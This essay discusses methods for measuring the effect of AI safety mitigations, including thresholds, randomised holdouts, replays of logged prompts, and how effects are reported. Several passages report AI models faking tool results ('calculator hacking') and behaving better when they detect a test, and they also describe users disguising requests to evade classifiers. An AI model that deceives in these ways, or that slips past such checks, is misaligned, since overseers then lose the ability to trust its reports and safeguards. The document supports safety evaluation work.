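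Comparing conversations by their maximum scores is a problem because the treatment can change later scores. Suppose a conversation reaches 0.51, the model refuses, and the user leaves. The maximum stays at 0.51, though it might have climbed to 0.9 without the refusal. Conversations with maximum scores just above the threshold therefore include some that would have scored much higher without the refusal, while those just below never reached the threshold, so the two groups are no longer alike. Using the first score that comes close to the threshold, as the Facebook study did, avoids this problem.

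Retries cause a related problem. A user whose message scores 0.52 can edit it until it scores 0.48 and goes through, so the comparison group just below the threshold fills up with persistent users. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* points out that the standard design still works if people only partly control their score and chance determines the rest, as with a student's exam mark, but repeated attempts remove the element of chance. An evaluator can keep only first attempts, and can plot the scores to see whether conversations pile up just under the threshold.

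A rarely triggered mitigation may also have too few conversations near its threshold for a precise estimate. With 1,500 conversations on each side and harm rates of 6% and 2%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, and adjusting for the trend in harm on either side roughly doubles it. The Sonnet 4.5 system flagged 0.05% of queries. If a tenth of those were close enough to the threshold to use, collecting 1,500 of them would take about 30 million queries. Including conversations further from the threshold provides more data, but those conversations are less alike.

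### Before and after the mitigation goes live

A shadow log lacks Y(1), but the log after launch records it for the conversations the trigger stops, so an evaluator can compare the two periods. In the example at the start of this section, 20% of flagged conversations end in harm during the shadow period and 5% after launch. The difference of −15 percentage points is the ATT, and it covers all scores above the threshold, including those where matching and regression discontinuity lack a comparison group.

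The comparison works only if the flagged conversations would have gone equally badly in both periods. Writing F for "flagged",

live rate − shadow rate = ATT in the live period + (E[Y(0) | F, live] − E[Y(0) | F, shadow]).

The term in brackets is bias. It is zero if the traffic, the main model, the classifier and the threshold all stay the same.

News can change the traffic. Suppose that after launch a war prompts 2,000 additional innocent questions that the classifier flags by mistake. The live period now has 4,000 flagged conversations with 100 harmful replies, a rate of 2.5%. The before-and-after comparison gives −17.5 points, but the true ATT in the live period is −300/4,000, or −7.5 points, because the mitigation has no effect on half of the flagged conversations.

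User adaptation can mislead in a different way. Suppose instead that half of the 400 highest-scoring users learn to disguise their requests, so that the classifier no longer flags them. The other 1,800 flagged conversations produce 80 harmful replies, or 4.4%. The comparison gives −15.6 points, slightly better than before, but the mitigation now prevents only 220 harmful replies instead of 300, and its ATT has shrunk to −12.2 points. The estimate is too favorable because it includes the drop in the harmful reply rate caused by the worst users leaving the flagged group.

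The number of flags gives some warning, since it doubles in the first case and falls by a tenth in the second. The two changes could also happen together and partly cancel. An evaluator can instead compare the harm rate over all traffic before and after launch, which includes harm from users who evade the classifier. But this estimates the deployment effect, which other changes over time can easily obscure. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried this kind of comparison for Wikipedia's flagging system, but reverts varied too much over time for them to measure the change.

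The effect of Claude Fable 5's retrained cybersecurity classifier would be hard to measure from deployment logs. Anthropic suspended the model for all users on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, when the US government imposed export controls. It restored the model on 1 July and introduced the retrained classifier the same day. The earlier conversations come from people who tried a new model in its first three days, and they may differ a great deal from the July users. An evaluator comparing the two periods couldn't separate the classifier's effect from the change in users.

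Switching the mitigation on and off at random times over several weeks can reduce the problem, since no single news story then falls entirely in one period. Users still adapt, because they remember what happened to them the day before.

### The August 2026 biology update

A classifier update also allows a before-and-after comparison, but for a smaller group of conversations. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

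The 85% measures how often the mitigation fires, but not its effect. Comparing July's flagged conversations with September's wouldn't show the effect either, because a weaker model answered them in both months. The update helps show the effect on conversations that the old classifier would have flagged and the new one lets through, because these went to the fallback in July and to Fable 5 in September. To find them, an evaluator would have to run both versions of the classifier on both months' inputs.

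Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology conversations and the new one flags 150 of them. Suppose also that falling back lowers harm by 20 points in those 150 and makes no difference in the 850 that the update released. The ATT changes from −3 points to −20, but the mitigation prevents as much harm as before. A reader who saw only the two ATTs might think that Anthropic had made the fallback nearly seven times as effective.

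The later flags may not be a subset of the earlier ones. Releasing 900 conversations and flagging 50 new ones would also reduce the total by 85%, and the 50 would be a separate population with its own effect. For the released group, answer quality is probably the more useful outcome to measure, since Anthropic chose these questions because it considers them benign. Before August there was almost no evidence about how Fable 5 would answer them in ordinary use.

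Anthropic lists 6 August as the date of the update on its own apps and developer platform, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Until they did, the old and new classifiers ran at the same time on different platforms. An evaluator could subtract the change in outcomes on the other platforms from the change on Anthropic's over the same weeks, which removes the effect of any news that reached both. This assumes that the two groups of customers would otherwise have followed the same trend. The treatment also has to stay the same throughout, so the evaluator should leave out June, when the fallback model was still Opus 4.8.

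### Withholding the mitigation at random

A randomised holdout removes most of these difficulties. The classifier runs on all traffic, and whenever it flags a conversation, the system draws a random number to decide whether the mitigation acts. Chance alone separates the two groups, so the held-out conversations show what would have happened to the treated ones:

ATT = E[Y | flagged, mitigation acted] − E[Y | flagged, mitigation withheld].

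The analyst does not have to choose features or find matches, and the groups share the same weeks, news and model version.

The Wikimedia Foundation has run a test of this kind on a much milder intervention. Its Tone Check uses a language model to spot promotional wording in new contributors' edits and asks the contributors to reconsider. The plan, Wikimedia Foundation's *[MILESTONE] Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check*, compares edits that showed the prompt with control-group edits that "would have been shown" it. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* used the same comparison for another editing prompt, and eligibility was determined in both groups when the person tried to save the edit.

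Wikimedia Foundation's *[A/B Test] Report on Tone Check leading indicators* gave two weeks of results in September 2025. The prompt had appeared in 125 of the 1,377 new-content edits published in the test group, or 9%. Other editors reverted those edits less often than eligible control edits, by 5.3% on desktop and 19% on mobile. The revert rate across all new-content edits did not change significantly, as expected from dilution. If triggered edits and other edits had similar revert rates, a 19% reduction in reverts among 9% of edits would lower the overall rate by under 2%, far too little to detect in a sample of this size. The reductions among triggered edits are themselves early figures from few edits.

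In the same report, people who revised their text after seeing the prompt had about half the revert rate of the control group. That comparison isn't an ATT, because the people who chose to revise were probably more careful to begin with, and the control group also includes people who would not have revised.

The team considered lowering the model's threshold during the test so that the prompt would appear more often. It decided against this because the test would then have averaged over two triggered populations, which would have made the results hard to interpret.

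### What happens when the trigger fires again

If a user triggers a mitigation several times in one conversation, "withholding the mitigation" can mean several things. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, address this for AI agents that carry out long tasks. At each eligible step, such as a proposed change to a customer's order, they randomly decide whether to review the agent's action before it is carried out. The effect of one review depends on what happens at later steps, so they define separate effects for different continuations.

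Suppose a user makes two dangerous requests in a conversation and the classifier flags both. Each request that gets through has a 40% chance of getting a harmful reply, and a blocked request never gets one. The outcome is whether the conversation contains any harmful reply.

| Comparison | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Block the first request or not, with the second always blocked | −40 |
| Block the first or not, with the second blocked half the time | −32 |
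| Block the first or not, with the second never blocked | −24 |
| Block both or neither | −64 |

A holdout that randomises each message separately gives a version of the effect in the second row. A holdout that fixes the decision for a whole conversation gives the effect in the last row, which is the effect of having the mitigation work as designed. Sawarni and colleagues show that data from message-level randomisation can also estimate the other effects, given further assumptions. But these estimates become difficult for long sequences of decisions, because few trajectories follow any one sequence.

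Effects can also outlast the conversation. Twitter tested a prompt that asked people to reconsider a post when a model classified it as offensive. *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) reports that people cancelled 9% of these posts and revised 22%, and that prompted users posted 6% fewer offensive tweets overall. The prompt changed future posts as well as the one that triggered it. If a user is treated on Monday and held out on Tuesday, Monday's prompt can still affect Tuesday's outcome. Randomising by user avoids this. The estimate is then the effect on users who trigger the mitigation, including all their later conversations.

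### Objections to holdouts

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say platforms avoid experiments like these because exempting some users from moderation leaves up content that may hurt other people, and because malicious users could exploit the randomness. Both reasons apply to AI systems, and the first is more serious. In the example with 2,000 flagged conversations, withholding the mitigation from 5% of them would cause about 15 more harmful replies.

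A developer can limit the harm from withholding a mitigation by withholding it less often where the danger is greatest. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes a similar approach to fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, which let through a random share of the payments its system would have blocked. The share is larger near the threshold and almost zero at the highest scores, and the company can set a monthly budget for the fraud it is willing to accept. The system logs each payment's probability of being let through, and the analyst weights each payment that got through by the inverse of that probability.

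The comparison needs weights when the holdout rate varies by score. Suppose the developer withholds the mitigation from 10% of flagged conversations in the lowest score group, 5% in the middle group and 1% in the highest. That gives 100, 30 and 4 held-out conversations. Comparing the raw averages gives −6.8 points, because most of the held-out conversations are borderline cases from the lowest group. Weighting each conversation by one over the probability of its actual assignment, mitigated or held out, recovers the ATT of −15.

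This scheme causes about 11 additional harmful replies, compared with 20 if the developer held out 134 conversations at the same rate in every group. However, its estimate is less precise, with a standard error of about 5.6 points instead of 3.5. Each of the four held-out conversations in the top group stands for 100, so a single harmful reply among them moves the estimate by five points. If the developer never withholds the mitigation above a score of 0.8, the holdout gives an effect only for flagged conversations below that score.

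Another reply is to give everyone some protection and randomise which kind. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock did this with Koko, a mental health app, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*. When a classifier flagged users as being in crisis, they were randomly assigned one of two responses. Such a trial is much easier to defend than one that gives half of the users nothing. It estimates how much better one response is than the other in the flagged population, so it has the same limit as Facebook's comparison of deletion with hiding.

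Developers can also commit in advance to conditions for stopping. One of the rules the Wikimedia Foundation set before its test began was to pause its plans to expand the feature if completed edits fell by 20% or more. For a safety holdout, the more important rule would be to end the experiment once the mitigation has clearly proved protective.

Assigning the holdout by account instead of by message partly answers the objection that people could game it. If the system withholds the mitigation from a random 5% of messages, someone who sends the same dangerous request 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. If the system decides once for each account, that chance falls to 5%, however often the person tries. Someone with 50 accounts again has a 92% chance, so the developer may also need to link accounts or exclude new ones from the holdout, though every exclusion narrows the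 population that the result describes.

None of these arguments justifies giving working bioweapon instructions to a random sample of users. For the highest-stakes mitigations, an evaluator who wants to know Y(0) has to find it without showing the response to any user, for example by regenerating it privately.

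## Replaying logged prompts without the mitigation

An AI developer can often get close to seeing how a model would have replied without a mitigation. The log contains the text the model had been given when the mitigation fired, so the developer can run the model on that text again with the mitigation off. This is called a replay. A doctor has no similar way to find out how a patient who took a drug would have done without it.

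The evaluator starts with the conversations where the mitigation fired, or a random sample of them, and cuts each one at the point where it fired. Everything the model had read by then stays fixed, including files, earlier messages and the developer's own instructions. The same version of the model then writes a reply with the mitigation off. It does so in an isolated system, where no user sees the text and the model can't act on anything real. A grader scores the logged reply and the regenerated one by the same rules, ideally without knowing which is which. The estimate is

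ATT estimate = average over triggered conversations of [Y(1) − Ỹ(0)],

where Ỹ(0) is the outcome of the regenerated reply.

Replaying a logged prompt without the mitigation makes each conversation its own control. Both replies answer the same words from the same user, so intent and account history can't confound the comparison, even if the log doesn't record them. Replay also doesn't require overlap between treated and untreated conversations. When the improved classifier fired on every high-risk conversation in the three-band log, matching gave −4.5 points. Replaying those conversations would show that 40% of them end in harm without the mitigation, which gives the true ATT of −17.3 points. Anthropic could likewise settle the question about Agents' Last Exam by running the diverted tasks on Fable 5 without its safeguards.

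Replay can also be more precise than matching. In the original three-band log, one regenerated reply per triggered conversation gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, compared with 1.7 for matching with replacement, which reuses 200 conversations as comparisons for 800. Ten regenerated replies per conversation would lower the standard error to about 0.6.

Grading errors shrink the estimate even when they are the same for both replies. If the grader catches a share s of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then

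measured effect = (s − f) × true effect.

With s at 90% and f at 2%, a true ATT of −15.9 points would be measured as −14.0. If the grader is stricter with one model's writing style than another's, the error could go in either direction.

### Triggers that read the answer

Replaying from the prompt can underestimate the mitigation's effect when the classifier reads the model's answer as well as the prompt. In the earlier example of 1,000 identical dangerous prompts, the classifier blocked all 400 harmful answers and the true ATT was −100 points. If the evaluator replays those 400 conversations from the prompt, the model refuses 60% of the time, as it did before, and the estimate is only −40 points. The mitigation fired because the model had already given a harmful answer, but the replay generates a new answer that may be harmless.

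If the developer stored the blocked answers, the evaluator can grade them directly, because a complete blocked answer is Y(0). If the classifier cut an answer off partway, the evaluator can have the model continue from where it stopped.

Another solution is to replay all 1,000 prompts twice, once with the mitigation armed and once with it off. The harm rate is 0% with it armed and 40% with it off, so the deployment effect is −40 points. The mitigation fires in 40% of the armed runs, so the ATT is −40 divided by 0.4, or −100 points.

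### Choosing the population

An evaluator with a replay system can estimate any of the main effects by choosing which conversations to replay and which settings to compare. The values below are for the original three-band log.

| Conversations replayed | Settings compared | Effect estimated | Value in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those where the mitigation fired | Fired and off | ATT | −15.9 |
| A random sample of those where it did not fire | Forced on and off | ATU | −0.47 |
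| A random sample of all traffic | Forced on and off | ATE | −0.75 |
| A random sample of all traffic | Armed as usual and off | Deployment effect | −0.285 |

The ATE is much easier to estimate by replay than by matching, because the evaluator can force the mitigation to fire on as many low-risk conversations as needed instead of relying on the 90 in the log. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would give the ATE with a standard error of about 0.12 points. The evaluator still has to decide what forcing the mitigation to fire means, since it sometimes refuses and sometimes switches models.

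Replaying all traffic to estimate the deployment effect is usually wasteful, because most conversations would be the same with the mitigation on or off. Replaying only the conversations that triggered it and multiplying their average effect by the firing rate gives the same answer with far fewer runs, as long as the trigger depends only on the input or the evaluator keeps the text that triggered it.

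Replaying hand-picked conversations does not estimate any of these effects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, some of them run with a safeguard called safety context. The safeguard combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations because, OpenAI explains, a later request may cause concern only in light of an earlier chat. Comparing results with and without it would give its average effect on a deliberately hard test set. To estimate its ATT, an evaluator would need a representative sample of the conversations where it acted, along with the earlier chats it drew on.

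### How closely replays resemble real traffic

The best evidence on replay's fidelity comes from OpenAI, which uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They cut off conversations with one model at a user message and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as harassment and inventing tool results. They then compared the predicted rates with those in the newer model's real traffic.

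Across 60 combinations of category and release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be predicted as about 15 or 7.

The correlation overstates how well replay forecasts, because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others. GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, and any forecast that roughly separates the common categories from the rare ones will correlate well with them. Using only the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Williams and colleagues found no overall evidence that replay beat that assumption. Replay did better in 8 of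 the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. The model and prompts were the same as in production, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the replay environment. They also compared GPT-5.4's regenerated replies in old and new conversations to isolate the effect of changes in what users wrote. The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers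 suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software they used to run the model and the production software.

This study compared models and never tested switching a mitigation on or off, so using replay to measure a mitigation extends the method. Measuring a mitigation in retrospect is easier than forecasting in one way, because the evaluator already has the conversations where it fired and doesn't need to predict what users will write. But the replay environment still introduces errors. The accuracy figures also describe general ChatGPT traffic without file attachments, whereas a mitigation fires on unusual conversations, sometimes because of an attached file.

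### Regenerating both replies

An evaluator can remove some of the environment's error by regenerating the reply with the mitigation on as well. Suppose the environment understates the rate of harmful replies by a factor of 1.5. In the original three-band log, the regenerated rate without the mitigation would be 14.6% instead of 21.9%. Comparing that with the logged rate of 6.0% gives an ATT of −8.6 points. If the evaluator regenerates both replies and the same error affects both, the rates are 14.6% and 4.0%, and the estimate is −10.6 points. This is still too small in magnitude, but the relative reduction of 73% is correct. With an error as large as the one for calculator hacking, comparing logged replies with regenerated ones would make the mitigation appear to increase harm by 4.9 points.

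For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed conversations with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and compared the two replays, to remove confounders introduced by its own system. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2. If a mitigation switches models, the error may differ between the two models, because the replay environment may reproduce one model's behavior better than the other's.

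Agents are harder to replay because their replies depend on tools. Running an agent on live systems with a safeguard switched off could cause the harm the safeguard exists to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When this simulator had no extra help, a judge comparing a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services raised this to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

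OpenAI used the same approach to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from its staff. Its monitor flagged severe misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a replay without the mitigation will underestimate Y(0), and the mitigation will look less useful than it is. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol on tasks where neither model mentioned being evaluated, though this check misses any awareness that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

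Rare harms are hard to measure by replaying general traffic. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Replaying only flagged conversations helps if the harm is concentrated in them. The classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 0.05% of queries, so a harm that occurs once in 200,000 queries, and only in flagged ones, would occur in 1% of the flagged queries.

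Outside researchers can replay public conversations, but they usually can't switch off a developer's safeguards. OpenAI tested replaying public conversations with about 100,000 from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private traffic. An outsider with access to the model without its safeguards could estimate an ATT for the WildChat conversations that trigger the safeguards, but those conversations may differ greatly from the ones that trigger the safeguards today.

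### What the user would have done next

A replay ends with the model's reply, so it can measure only response-level outcomes, such as whether the reply contains dangerous detail. User-level outcomes, such as whether the person tries again or comes to harm, depend on what happens afterwards. The log contains the user's next message, but the user wrote it in response to the logged reply. After a refusal, that message might be "Why won't you help?", which would make no sense after a full answer.

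The two kinds of outcome can give very different effects. Suppose a mitigation refuses 100 requests, 40 of which would otherwise have received a harmful reply. The response-level ATT is −40 percentage points. If 30 of those 40 users reword the request and get the harmful reply a few minutes later, the ATT for whether the user ever gets one is −10 percentage points. The gap is larger still with a crisis message, because a replay can confirm that the message appears and that the rest of the reply is appropriate, but not whether anyone calls the number in it.

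A second language model could play the user and continue the conversation. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, but they were forecasting the model's behavior, not the user's. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for how closely its behavior and feedback resembled those of real users, while humans scored 92.7. The participants were doing tasks set by researchers, so the results are weak evidence of how well a simulator would imitate someone in a crisis or someone determined to build a weapon.

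To measure user-level effects, an evaluator therefore needs real users who did and didn't get the mitigation, for example from a randomised holdout.

### Combining a replay with a small experiment

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows how to combine a replay with a small experiment on real users. The paper considers a log in which users chose their own model. A user who likes short answers may choose a model known for them and also rate it more highly, so comparing the models' logged ratings is misleading. The paper's solution uses a replay to find out what each model would have written, and an experiment that assigns models at random to find out how users would have responded to it.

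Let x be the conversation so far, m the reply and a the model. The experiment gives r(x, m), the average outcome when users in conversation x receive reply m. The replay generates the replies that model a would write. Then

value of model a in conversation x = average of r(x, m) over the replies m that model a generates,

and averaging over conversations gives the model's overall value. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the replay are enough to identify this value. The log isn't necessary, however large it is, and serves only to make the estimate of r less noisy.

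A developer could apply the method to a mitigation by letting *a* stand for "on" or "off". Suppose the developer wants to know how often users get what they need when biology questions fall back to a weaker model. The numbers in this example are invented, and for simplicity *r* depends only on the type of reply.

| Reply | Users who get what they need (experiment) | Share of replies, fallback off (replay) | Share of replies, fallback on (replay) |
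|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| Vague | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Refusal | 10% | 10% | 30% |

Without the fallback, 67% of users get what they need (0.7 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.1 × 10%). With it, 47% do, so the effect is −20 points. The experiment alone would also give an unbiased estimate, but the replay can make the estimate more precise, because the developer can generate many more replies than the experiment shows to users.

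The proof assumes that the replay reproduces the live system's replies and that the mitigation affects users only through the reply. If users see a notice that the model has switched, the notice must count as part of the reply. If the trigger uses account history, that history must be part of x. The proof also covers only a single reply, because once the user responds, their hidden intentions influence what the model writes next. The method can therefore estimate whether a reply satisfied the user, but not how a mitigation changes a long conversation.

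Jin and Syrgkanis tested how much the log helps by comparing methods for recommending a model to summarise news articles. They measured how far each recommendation fell short of the best available model, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 experimental results and 2,000 log entries, the average shortfall was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 using the best method that drew on the log. With 200 experimental results, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 compared with 0.0128. They created both the log and the experiment by resampling stored summaries, and advise confirming any real deployment decision with a live randomised test.

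The overall value is an average over the conversations in the experiment, so it also depends on which conversations the developer includes. The difference between "on" and "off" is an ATT if the developer randomises the mitigation among all flagged conversations, and an ATE if it randomises among all traffic. If the developer exempts the highest-scoring conversations from the experiment for safety, replaying them shows what the model would have written, but the experiment provides no data on how those users would have responded.

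## What a report must say beyond ATE or ATT

Suppose an evaluator reports an unbiased estimate of the mitigation's effect in the three-band log as −15.9 points. A reader who assumes that the estimate covers all users would conclude that the mitigation prevents 15,900 harmful replies per 100,000 conversations. That is impossible, because only 1,210 would have occurred without the mitigation. It actually prevents 285. Labeling the estimate "ATT" prevents this mistake, at least for readers who know the term.

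Readers can make the same mistake with published claims. OpenAI announced that an update to ChatGPT's default model cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% in challenging mental health conversations, which are rare. OpenAI initially estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the 65% applied only to those messages, and every one of them had previously received a poor reply, the update would have improved 65 replies in every million. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* covers the same announcement and names the topics concerned, but someone who saw only the headline could think that most of ChatGPT's unsafe replies had disappeared. The update had no trigger, so "ATT" would be the wrong label, but naming the population would have helped in the same way. OpenAI does this elsewhere, warning that error rates on its deliberately difficult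 mental health tests "are not representative of average production traffic".

Academic researchers leave out the population too. The World Bank post *Thank you for clarifying the estimand in your paper* describes a review of 34 articles in two leading journals, all of which used instrumental variables. This method estimates the effect only for people whose treatment depended on some outside nudge, but only two of the articles mentioned this. Berk Özler, who wrote the post, hopes that specialists can fill in the missing population themselves but doubts that policymakers can.

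### When the developer moves the threshold

The ATT of a safety mitigation is its average effect on the conversations that the developer's trigger selects. The developer can therefore change the ATT by changing the trigger, even if the mitigation's effect on each conversation stays the same.

Suppose the developer lowers the threshold so that the mitigation fires on 50% of medium-risk conversations instead of 10%. Everything else in the three-band log stays the same. The mitigation now fires 5,390 times, and the ATT is

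(800 × −30 + 4,500 × −5 + 90 × 0) / 5,390 = −8.6 points.

| | Fires on 10% of medium band | Fires on 50% of medium band |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | 1.79% | 5.39% |
| ATE in points | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| ATT in points | −15.9 | −8.6 |
| Harmful replies prevented per 100,000 | 285 | 465 |
| Firings per harmful reply prevented | 6.3 | 11.6 |

After the threshold change, the mitigation prevents 63% more harm, but the ATT is about half what it was. The ATE stays the same because it doesn't depend on the threshold. A reader who has only one of these estimates will therefore conclude either that the mitigation got worse or that nothing changed.

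The extra 3,600 firings at the lower threshold prevent 180 harmful replies, or one for every 20 firings, and most of the other firings affect people who would have received a harmless answer. Readers need the firing rate to weigh that trade-off and judge whether the lower threshold is an improvement.

A developer could also improve its ATT by protecting fewer people, so a regulator who ranked developers by ATT would reward those with the highest thresholds for triggering the mitigation. If the mitigation fired only on the 800 high-risk conversations, the ATT would be −30 points, nearly twice the original figure, but the mitigation would prevent only 240 harmful replies.

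### Comparing two developers

Two developers with identical mitigations and thresholds can still report different ATTs. Suppose a second developer has riskier users, with 3,000 high-risk, 7,000 medium-risk and 90,000 low-risk conversations. Within each band, the mitigation fires at the same rate and has the same effect as it does for the first developer. The second developer's ATT is −23.7 points, compared with −15.9 for the first, and its mitigation prevents 755 harmful replies per 100,000 conversations. The first developer's own ATT could change in the same way if its traffic shifted over six months.

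Health researchers have long had this problem when comparing hospitals. A standardised mortality ratio divides a hospital's deaths by the number expected if its patients had died at national rates, and multiplies by 100. Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, describe two hospitals with identical performance, where 80% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk patients die. High-risk patients make up 40% of admissions at one and 30% at the other, so the ratios differ, at 105 and 112. Each ratio is weighted by the hospital's own patients, just as an ATT is weighted by the conversations that one developer's trigger selected. *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* derives the more general result that moving patients from one risk group to another generally changes a hospital's ratio, even if its death rates in both groups are as expected.

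The remedy is to use the same weights for both averages being compared. *Treatment effects for marginal decision-makers* (Deng, 2025), a preliminary note, applies this to a Belgian reform that exempted firms from payroll tax on their first employee. The reform changed which firms became employers, and it may also have changed the wages that new employers paid. The note therefore defines two average effects, one weighted by each firm's chance of hiring before the reform and the other by its chance afterwards. Either can be reasonable, depending on the policy question, but subtracting one group's average from the other's mixes the reform's effect with the change in who was hiring.

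The same approach can separate the effect of improving the mitigation from the effect of changing the trigger. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold as before and also improves the fallback model, so that the effect grows from −30 to −33 points in the high band and from −5 to −6 in the medium band. The ATT still shrinks, from −15.9 to −9.9, even though the mitigation works better in both bands. Weighting the new band effects by the old trigger's firings gives −17.8, which can be compared with −15.9 because only the mitigation differs.

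### Effects by fixed risk band

A developer could avoid choosing weights by publishing the effect, the number of conversations and the firing rate in each risk band. In the three-band log, the effects of −30, −5 and 0 don't change when the threshold does. Readers can also apply them to their own traffic. A company whose conversations are 0.1% high-risk and 2% medium-risk could work out that, with the original threshold, the mitigation would prevent about 34 harmful replies per 100,000.

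Medical researchers already report treatment effects separately by level of risk. Rekkas, van Klaveren and colleagues (2023), in *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity*, compared two types of blood pressure drug in three US insurance databases. They grouped patients by whether their predicted two-year risk of a heart attack was below 1%, between 1% and 1.5%, or above 1.5%. In the Medicaid data, choosing diuretics over the alternative prevented heart attacks in 0.25% of the lowest-risk patients and 1.57% of the highest-risk ones, so the average for the whole database would have described neither group well.

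It is difficult to decide where the bands lie. Rekkas and colleagues built a separate risk model for each database and list this as a limitation, because a 1.5% risk may not mean the same thing in all three. Two AI developers who each used their own classifier's score would have a worse problem, because a score of 0.8 from one classifier has no fixed relation to 0.8 from another. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* notes that the PATH statement, a set of guidelines for studying how treatment effects vary, recommends using a high-quality risk model developed outside the study where one exists. For mitigations, an outside body could publish a grader that rates each conversation up to the point where the trigger could fire, and every developer could run it on its own logs without sharing them.

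The grader would have to predict harm without the mitigation. If it is trained on outcomes from traffic where the mitigation was armed, its predictions will partly reflect how well the mitigation works. The better the mitigation, the lower the risk it would predict for the most dangerous conversations. In the three-band log, 40% of high-risk conversations would end in harm without the mitigation, but only 16% do with it armed. If the mitigation fired on every high-risk conversation, the rate would be 10%, not far above the medium band's 7.5%.

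Risk also depends on the main model. Even with no mitigation, one developer's model may refuse a request that another's answers in full. If the bands are based on the chance of a harmful reply, the same request can fall into different bands at different companies. If they are based on what the user asked for, the request stays in one band, but part of any difference between the companies' results in that band will come from their main models.

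The number of bands also matters. Nicholl and colleagues note that their method is exact only if everyone in a category has the same risk. Suppose the 3,600 medium-risk conversations newly flagged after the threshold change come from the milder end of the band, where the effect is −3 points instead of −5. The average effect among triggered medium-risk conversations then moves from −5 to −3.4, so the band's effect isn't fixed. Narrower bands reduce this problem but leave some bands with too few cases. Nicholl and colleagues recommend about ten categories with roughly equal numbers of deaths, after finding that ten categories ranked 146 English hospitals almost exactly as 25 did (a correlation of 0.998).

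An empty band can reverse a comparison. In another of Nicholl and colleagues' examples, one hospital is 20% worse than another for both adults and the elderly but admits no children. The usual formula counts the missing children as zero deaths, so the hospital appears 20% better. If a developer's classifier caught every high-risk conversation, there are none left to compare them with, and the developer should mark that band "not estimated" instead of omitting it from the total. Rekkas and colleagues similarly withheld their results for the highest-risk patients in one database because the people taking the two drugs were too different to compare.

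### Effects that neither label covers

The ATE and the ATT can both be correct and still leave out much of what a mitigation does. A user who gets a refusal may rephrase the request, which leaves a trace in the log, or take it to another company's model, which doesn't. Suppose a third of the people behind the 285 prevented replies get the same detail from another service. The mitigation then prevents 285 harmful replies from this model but stops only 190 people from getting the detail. The developer can estimate the first number from its own log, but not the second.

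A mitigation can also affect people it isn't applied to. For example, deleting a Facebook comment reduced rule-breaking by others in the thread. Statisticians call this interference, and it can bias even a randomised holdout. Suppose users without the mitigation post their answers on a forum, where users whose requests were blocked can read them. If that raises the share of blocked high-risk users who get the harmful detail from 10% to 15%, the measured effect is −25 percentage points instead of −30.

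*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes standards for trials that measure how access to AI affects people. It finds that earlier guidelines neglect this kind of spillover, and advises randomising whole groups where people influence one another. For example, a developer could assign all of an organisation's accounts to the same arm. This wouldn't prevent spillover through a public forum, which people from every organisation can read.

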